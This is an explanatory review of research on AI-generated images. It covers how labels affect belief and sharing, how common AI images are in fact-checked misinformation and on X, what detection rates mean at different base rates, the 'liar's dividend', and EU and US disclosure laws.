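Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites, tested AI-generated pictures without asking anyone to look for them. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an article written by AI, describes the study. The researcher, Rachel Banawa, showed 77 American adults six versions of an invented consulting firm's homepage that differed only in the main picture. Three pictures came from ChatGPT Images 2.0 and three from stock photo libraries. Participants saw each version for ten seconds, then rated how trustworthy and professional it seemed.

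The ratings for the two kinds of picture did not differ significantly, though the AI-generated pictures scored 0.4 points higher for authenticity. With 77 people and six pictures, the study could have missed a small difference in trust, but there was no sign of a large one. Most participants had little interest in whether the pictures were AI-generated.

Participants who suspected AI rated the whole site lower, whether or not they were right. One of them dismissed a photograph of real people as fake. But according to Pipeline Mag, the study doesn't report how many people were suspicious or test whether the difference could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether suspicion lowered people's trust or whether people who already disliked the site were more likely to find fault with its picture.

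Randomly assigning what people believe about a picture avoids this problem. In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated professional-looking headshots, some AI-generated and others photographs of the same people. The researchers varied whether they disclosed AI use. Participants rated the AI-generated pictures higher in quality than the photographs, but disclosure lowered those ratings. A viewer's own suspicion may have a different effect, because she can't be sure she is right.

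Product pictures gave a less consistent result. Pipeline Mag also describes an experiment by Yang, Liu, He and Chu, in which 276 people saw a page selling either a power bank or a perfume. The picture had an "AI-generated" label, a "human-generated" label or no label. The AI label lowered perceived authenticity by about half a point for the power bank, which was barely significant (p = 0.049). Across both products, the drop was about half as large and not significant (p = 0.144). The "human-generated" label made no significant difference.

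### Labels and the truth of a claim

Several platforms now label AI-generated images, and the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure. A label such as "AI-generated" indicates only where an image came from, but people may also take it as a sign of whether the accompanying claim is true.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared labels that describe how an image was made with labels that warn of possible harm. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. However, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out, every post in the experiment was both misleading and AI-generated. The results therefore don't show whether participants judged the claims more carefully or disbelieved anything with a label. Either would reduce belief in false claims, but only the second would also lead people to reject true claims.

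Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore varied the image and the claim separately. They showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half of the posts had AI-generated images, split evenly between true and false claims. The rest paired true or false claims with human-made images. For each post, participants said whether they believed the claim.

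One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and the last saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. The table combines the two groups that saw labels.

| Post | Believed the claim, no labels | Believed the claim, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 16% | 14% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 40% |
| False claim, human-made image | 28% | 32% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 36% |

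(Approximate values for a typical participant and post, calculated from the published statistical model. The rows use different claims, so they should be compared across and not down.)

The labels helped people slightly with false claims illustrated by AI images, which they correctly rejected 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But the labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. People seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false and, less consistently, the absence of a label as a sign that it was true. Overall, they were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when labels were present (a d′ of 0.41 instead of 0.47).

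Participants relied on the labels even when some were wrong. False claims with AI images were more convincing in the group that saw some wrong labels, where a third of those images had no label. Someone spreading a false story could therefore benefit from getting an AI image past the labelling system.

Relying on labels might be more useful elsewhere than it was in this experiment. Exactly half of the claims with AI images were true, so a label gave no information about whether a claim was true. In a feed where AI images usually accompanied false claims, disbelieving labelled posts would be a crude but helpful rule. The researchers also couldn't find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. The labels reduced belief in true claims with AI images, but such posts may be less common in practice than in the experiment.

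Participants also behaved differently from people scrolling normally. The researchers had told them to identify false claims, and participants believed fewer than half of the true ones. In the group with only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed AI-generated images without labels, although there were none. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but they suggest that many people had mistaken human-made pictures for AI-generated ones.

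*It Works When It Works* reports a different result from two online experiments with political images. Labels made people think that humans had played a smaller part in creating an image, whether or not it was AI-generated. The labels had no effect on how true people thought the image was. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found effects of only a few percentage points, which another experiment could easily miss. People may also judge political images by their existing opinions, which would make a label less likely to change their minds.

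In the second experiment in *It Works When It Works*, seeing labelled AI images hardly changed how people judged later, unlabelled AI images. The paper attributes this to the missing label making an image seem more authentic while the earlier labels made people more sceptical in general, so that the two effects cancelled out. Because the total effect was close to zero, the evidence for two opposing effects depends on how well the analysis separated them.

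### Sharing, buying and paying

Labels on AI images have affected what people believe more than what they say they would share. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews research on labelling, reports that labels saying only that an image came from AI had little effect on intentions to engage with misleading posts. Labels that warned of harm worked better. Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs. All ten led people to think the content was AI-generated or edited, but none changed how much people engaged with it. *It Works When It Works* also found no effect on engagement intentions.

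This makes sense if people share pictures because they are funny, beautiful or useful in an argument, since a picture can be any of these without being a photograph. A warning that a post is misleading gives people a more direct reason not to share it.

In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, by contrast, labeling a headline as AI-generated made people less willing to share it and lowered its perceived accuracy (Altay and Gilardi, 2024, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*). Both effects appeared whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. Participants did not equate "AI-generated" with "false", but they assumed that AI had done all the work, which may be more worrying in a news report than in its illustration.

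The purpose of a picture also matters. A picture of a meal is supposed to show what the customer will get, whereas a stock picture on a consulting firm's homepage is mostly decoration. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments* that people were less inclined to buy food when its picture was labelled AI-generated. The effect was stronger for food with a higher price premium. The label seems to have made people doubt the picture's authenticity, the effort behind it and the taste of the food.

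In Yang and colleagues' study of product pages, the AI label was associated with a higher intention to buy after the analysis accounted for perceived authenticity and two other judgments. That figure can't show whether the label raised or lowered buying intentions overall, because it excludes any reduction caused by lower perceived authenticity. Pipeline Mag nevertheless takes it to mean that people were more likely to buy after seeing the label.

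Nearly all these results are about stated intentions, with nothing at stake for participants. One exception is a trust game by Zoe Purcell and colleagues, described in Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* Participants received a message from a stranger and decided how much real money to send in return. They sent no less when the message was labelled as written with AI help. The game used text, not images, but its result is a reason to be careful about predicting behaviour from ratings.

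### Recognising an AI image and being persuaded by it

People can know that something is AI-generated and still be influenced by it. The clearest evidence again comes from text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans arguments about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports that the arguments changed people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. The arguments were equally persuasive whether the label said an AI or a human expert had written them, and most participants believed the labels.

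An argument can be sound whoever wrote it, so this result may not hold for a picture that serves as evidence. If someone believes a flood happened only because she saw a photograph of it, she loses her reason to believe it when she learns that the photograph is AI-generated. But many pictures influence viewers by stirring emotion or by illustrating something they already believe.

In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, participants looked at faces they presumed to be AI-generated while researchers measured their psychological and neural responses. Smiles on these faces had less effect on participants' immediate emotional responses, but participants processed angry expressions much as they would on real faces. The study didn't test whether the faces changed anyone's opinions, but it suggests that flagging a hostile picture as fake may not remove its emotional effect.

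"Shrimp Jesus", a series of viral pictures that combined Jesus with a crustacean, is an extreme example of images that didn't need to pass as photographs. According to UC Davis, such images were highly profitable for the accounts that posted them. Few viewers can have mistaken them for photographs, so they would count as harmless if judged only by a detection test. They still took up people's attention, whether or not they changed anyone's beliefs.

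Conversely, generated images probably often pass as photographs without persuading anyone, though this attracts less notice. Most viewers seem to have taken the AI-generated pictures on the consulting firm's homepage for photographs, but the pictures did not measurably increase trust in the firm. Höltervennhoff and colleagues used only realistic-looking AI images, and people who saw no labels still rejected more than four in five of the accompanying false claims. The researchers asked only about the claims, so some people may have rejected them because they recognised the images as AI-generated. Others may have known the story was false or found it implausible, in which case a perfect imitation of a photograph would not have changed their answer.

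## AI images in real misinformation and what test scores say about the risk

People who warn about AI-generated images often use test scores to predict public harm. They argue that people cannot tell these images from photographs and will therefore believe the false stories that come with them. Because anyone can now make such images cheaply, they expect misinformation to do more damage.

The experiments support only part of this. People struggle with some images, and Das puts their success rate at 54% for recent generators. But players in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues were right about three quarters of the time, even though the team picked convincing images. People may also mistake an AI image for a photograph without believing the claim that comes with it. Even without labels, participants in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues rejected most false claims that came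 with AI images.

Easily made AI images might do more damage by adding to the falsehoods people see, or they might replace older kinds of picture that would have misled people just as well. The best evidence on this comes from outside the laboratory, in records of what fact-checkers and social media users have flagged.

### AI images were rare until 2023

*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) is the largest early count. Its 83 trained raters classified the claims in 135,838 English-language fact-checks, most of them published after 2016. About 80% of recent claims depended on a picture, video or recording, meaning the claim would have failed or become much weaker without it.

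AI-generated images were very rare among these claims until the spring of 2023, although people had worried about them since the late 2010s. By November 2023, when the data end, they had become nearly as common as pictures altered with ordinary editing software.

Even so, most misleading images were neither generated nor altered, but were usually pictures with a false description of what they showed. One showed the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore but was described as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. Being able to spot AI images doesn't help here, because a viewer can correctly decide that the picture is a photograph and still be wrong about where it was taken.

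The proportion of false claims that relied on images also kept falling after AI images arrived, as video became more popular. This fits the idea that AI images partly replaced other pictures, though the number of false claims that relied on images could still have risen.

Fact-checks are an imperfect record because fact-checkers choose what to investigate. In early 2023, many of them wrote about the same few AI images, such as one of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. Dufour and colleagues counted each image only once, but some of the rise may still reflect this burst of interest. They may also have missed some AI images, because they recorded an image as AI-generated only if the fact-check said it was, and they noticed several that looked AI-generated but weren't identified that way.

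### Monthly counts in Europe

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, has more recent figures. Its coordinator told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that EDMO sends its member fact-checkers a monthly questionnaire. The results include the number of articles about false content created or altered with AI, whether images, video or audio.

| Month | Fact-checking articles | About AI content | Share |
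|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

The November figure was a record, according to EDMO (2025), and EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) reported another record for December. The share reached 20% in January 2026 and again in March, during the American and Israeli war on Iran. It had fallen to about 11% by May. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) links the rise in June to a trend for AI-generated pictures and videos of football fans, including one dressed as Hitler.

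AI content is far more common among fact-checked falsehoods than it was before 2023. But the number of articles hasn't risen steadily in recent months, and was almost the same in June 2026 as in November 2025. News events seem to explain much of the month-to-month change.

These are also counts of articles, so an image that ten organisations debunk may count ten times. The number of organisations that replied each month ranged from 32 to 38 between December and June. The counts don't measure how many people saw or believed each item.

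ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a higher figure. It found AI content in 683 of 2,189 fact-checked claims worldwide (31%) from January to 21 April 2026. It describes these claims only as a sample that gives an idea of what is circulating, so how the claims were chosen may explain the difference.

### Recent wars

Dufour and colleagues wrote that predictions of a major event dominated by AI-generated misinformation had not yet come true when their data ended in 2023. Less than two years later, EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) described the conflict of June 2025 as the first in which AI-generated content was the leading kind of false news.

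AI was prominent again in disinformation about the 2026 Iran war. According to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026), 39% of all fact-checks in March concerned the war. AI images and videos showed strikes on Tel Aviv, an Israeli battalion surrendering and Iranian officials disguised in women's clothes.

People also kept using older methods. Chopra (2026), in *'Narrative war'*, reported for the news agency AFP that recycled images and video game footage were circulating alongside AI-generated combat scenes. EDMO's fact-checkers found old photographs passed off as new destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh. Someone exaggerating an attack could use any of these, so the number of AI images is a poor guide to how much misinformation there would have been without them.

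### Misleading posts on X

On the social network X, volunteers can write a correction, called a Community Note, for a post they consider misleading. Others rate the note, and X displays it once people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected notes about pictures and videos from January 2021 to January 2026, including notes that X never displayed. They sorted the notes using keywords and an AI model, then checked a sample by hand.

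| Type of content | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic, with a misleading description | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

(Based on 66,135 image cases and 86,131 video cases.)

The number of AI-generated images in this collection rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 5,520 in 2025. Some of this growth may have come from the expansion of Community Notes. Real pictures with misleading descriptions were still the largest group.

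AI images were overrepresented among viral posts, which Chrysidis and colleagues defined as the top 1% for likes, reposts and replies each month. On average, AI images' share of viral posts was 1.56 times their share of all flagged image posts. At that ratio, if they made up 16% of the flagged image posts in a month, they would make up about 25% of the viral ones. Much of their popularity came from likes, while misdescribed pictures drew relatively more replies and reposts. A like may mean that someone believes a picture, or only that they enjoy it.

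Corrections also came more slowly for AI images, which took a median of 11.7 hours to get a note, compared with 9.4 hours for misdescribed pictures. Once someone had written a note, people were about as likely to agree on it as on notes about other images. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws in AI content make agreement easier.

The largest gap in this record is the AI images nobody recognised. Their number is unknown, and they matter most if people cannot tell AI images from photographs. Flawed content can still spread, though. GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* describes AI-generated videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers, some of which drew millions of views despite undeniable technical faults.

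### Voters who say AI ads fooled them

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the American midterm elections of November 2026, so most of the evidence comes from polls. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a March survey in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the elections. The survey measured how worried people were about this content, not how much of it they had seen.

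In October, a poll by Scripps News and Talker Research seemed to show that the worry was justified. The headline of Rafferty (2026), *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, gives the result. (Another version of the same article, *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, has a slightly lower figure.)

A poll like this can't measure how many people AI ads have fooled. People who still believe a fabricated scene is real will answer no, because they don't know it fooled them. Some who answer yes may be wrong about the ad, since people often mistake real pictures for AI-generated ones. The true share could therefore be much higher or lower than 43%.

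The word "fooled" is ambiguous too. It could mean that a voter took an actor for a real person for a few seconds, which is unlikely to affect her vote, or that she believed for weeks that a candidate had said something he never said, which is likely to affect it.

A better study would show some voters an AI-generated ad and others no ad, then ask both groups what they believed about the candidate. Questions about AI would come last so they couldn't make anyone suspicious. The difference between the groups' answers would show the ad's effect, whether or not voters realized it had fooled them.

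That design would also pick up effects on people who recognised the ad as artificial. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the ad's emotional impact can persist even then. But AI can also put voters off. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Axios that people on both the left and the right distrust AI, and that the politician Ken Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes he used on their own.

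### How often a suspicion is right

Detection scores are more informative about the risk when combined with prevalence, the share of images that are AI-generated. Suppose a viewer catches 76% of AI images and wrongly suspects 26% of photographs, like the average player in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues. The table shows her results for 10,000 pictures.

| | 2% AI-generated | 30% AI-generated |
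|---|---|---|
| AI images | 200 | 3,000 |
| AI images she suspects | 152 | 2,280 |
| Photographs she suspects | 2,548 | 1,820 |
| Share of her suspicions that are right | 5.6% | 55.6% |
| Share of the images she accepts that are AI-generated | 0.7% | 12.2% |

When 2% of the images are AI-generated, only about 6% of her suspicions are right, because there are 49 photographs for every AI image.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result more directly. She is about 2.9 times as likely to suspect an AI image as a photograph (76% divided by 26%), so her suspicion multiplies the odds that an image is AI-generated by 2.9. Odds of 1 to 49 become about 1 to 17. Her suspicions would be right half the time if about a quarter of the images were AI-generated.

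If 2% of the images were AI-generated, she would classify 98% of the images correctly by accepting them all as real, compared with 74% by using her judgment. If 30% were AI-generated, accepting them all would make her right 70% of the time, and using her judgment would raise this to about 75%.

Even if she raised her threshold for suspecting an image because AI images were rare, most of her suspicions would still be wrong. For example, if she wrongly suspected only 5% of photographs, she would catch about 38% of AI images. If 2% of the images she saw were AI-generated, about 14% of her suspicions would then be right.

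Software has the same problem. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on images from X, half of them AI-generated. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate, caught 55% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of the authentic ones. In that test, 79% of the images it flagged were AI-generated. If only 2% of the images had been AI-generated and the error rates were the same, about 7% of the flagged images would be AI-generated.

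The 2% and 30% are only examples. The counts by fact-checkers and Community Notes give the share of AI images among known falsehoods, which may be very different from their share of everything in someone's feed. Many AI images make no false claim, and most photographs are never fact-checked. The right figure also depends on the setting. An investigator reviewing suspicious insurance claims should expect many more AI images than someone looking through a friend's holiday pictures.

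### Why sceptics expect little change

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, mainly because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. The internet already holds far more false content than anyone could read, yet most people see little of it. Those who see a lot tend to look for it, because it suits their politics or because they distrust mainstream news. Using AI to make more of it doesn't give people more time or desire to look at it.

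They also doubt that better fakes will make much difference. People who spread false stories could already use editing software, but often don't bother because an old photograph with a new caption works well enough. In support of this, 60% of flagged image posts on X used authentic pictures, although that shows only that the method is common, not that it is as convincing as a good AI image.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after reviewing 78 election deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive. For the rest, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or an actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each.

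The review's 78 cases came from a list compiled by journalists, so they may not be typical, and the generators have improved since. But the review makes the right comparison, because showing that AI made a false story more harmful requires asking what its creator would have done without AI.

### Lower costs, fast-moving events and fraud

A few hundred dollars is a small sum for a political campaign but a lot for someone who posts dozens of pictures a day. According to EDMO's report for December 2025, people share AI content partly because they can earn money from the attention it gets on social media. Most of these pictures will attract little attention, but each costs almost nothing to make, so one that does well can pay for the rest. Demand still limits the total effect, since these pictures compete with one another for the same viewers.

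Demand for pictures can also rise suddenly in the first hours after an attack or a disaster, when few real ones exist. An old photograph may fill the gap if it happens to match the place, the weather and the buildings, but a generator can produce a picture to fit the story.

AI-generated images are also harder to debunk in one respect. Fact-checkers often expose an old or edited photograph by finding the original with a reverse image search, but as Dufour and colleagues point out, an AI-generated image has no original to find. This may be part of the reason AI images on X took longer to get their first note, though it could also be that people didn't suspect them at first.

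The sceptical case is weakest for private fraud. A fake photograph of a dented car has to convince only one insurance clerk, and a fake profile picture only one lonely person. These victims weren't looking for misinformation, so a lack of public demand for it does not protect them. Fact-checkers rarely see such pictures, so counts of public falsehoods miss almost all of them.

Detection tests resemble this situation more than they resemble scrolling through a feed, because a clerk may look at one image and try to judge whether it is genuine. In the test of synthetic legal evidence by Tan and colleagues, participants accepted about half of the images from the best generators as real. But a clerk can also ask for more photographs, check the customer's history or send someone to look at the car, so the harm depends on how well those checks work as well as on her ability to spot a fake.

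The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an assessment by experts from many countries, describes the use of AI content in scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but notes that systematic data on how often this happens are limited. It describes the use of AI to manipulate people as documented but not yet widespread.

### Real pictures dismissed as fake

AI images can also do harm without deceiving anyone. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera can claim the picture is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". Persily, an expert quoted by Axios, considers it a greater danger than AI-generated media fooling people.

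In March 2026, during the Iran war, a rumour spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, and people claimed that real footage of him was AI-generated. EDMO calls this "reverse disinformation" and lists the rumour among the four false stories that circulated most widely in the EU that month. According to Manara Magazine (2026), many people also dismissed real footage of Iranian missile strikes on Tel Aviv as fake.

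The false alarm rate is the most relevant test result here. Players in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues called about a quarter of real photographs AI-generated without being urged to. The three hardest images in Microsoft's quiz were real photographs of military scenes. Many people may therefore be ready to believe a government that dismisses a real war photograph as AI-generated.

Software may support such a denial. The six systems that Chrysidis and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of authentic images. Someone who wants to discredit a photograph can try several systems and publish only the result they want. People already cite chatbots as evidence in Community Notes, most often Grok, the chatbot built into X. During the war, Grok wrongly attributed real footage of a devastated school in Minab, Iran, to another country in replies to users.

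These cases show that people make false accusations of fakery and that the accusations can spread, but not how many people believed the accusations or would have rejected the footage without them. Politicians denied embarrassing evidence long before AI, and supporters who want to believe them may need little persuading.

The liar's dividend also makes public warnings harder to design. A campaign that tells people to distrust what they see could reduce the number of fakes they accept but make it easier to deny real events. Suppose 2% of images are AI-generated, and a campaign raises the hit rate by 20 percentage points and the false alarm rate by five. For every 10,000 images, people would catch 40 more AI images but wrongly doubt 490 more photographs.

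### Laws based on how an image looks

The European Union's AI Act defines a deep fake partly by how people would perceive it. The term covers AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". People and organisations that use AI to make a deep fake must disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026.

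Detection tests don't settle which images meet this definition, because "a person" could mean an average viewer, a careful one or anyone at all. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, some AI images fooled two thirds of players, while others fooled almost nobody. An image that fools one viewer in ten would count as a deep fake only on the broadest reading.

People in an ordinary detection test know to look for AI images. A court that relied on such a test could conclude that an image was obviously artificial, even though most people would have accepted it as real in their feed.

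At least 29 American states have passed laws that prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne. A rule based on how an ad was made doesn't require anyone to judge whom the ad would deceive, but it may also cover harmless uses of AI.

Neither approach addresses unaltered photographs with false captions, the most common kind of misleading image in the records from X. These photographs would carry no AI label, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that the absence of a label could make a false caption slightly more believable.
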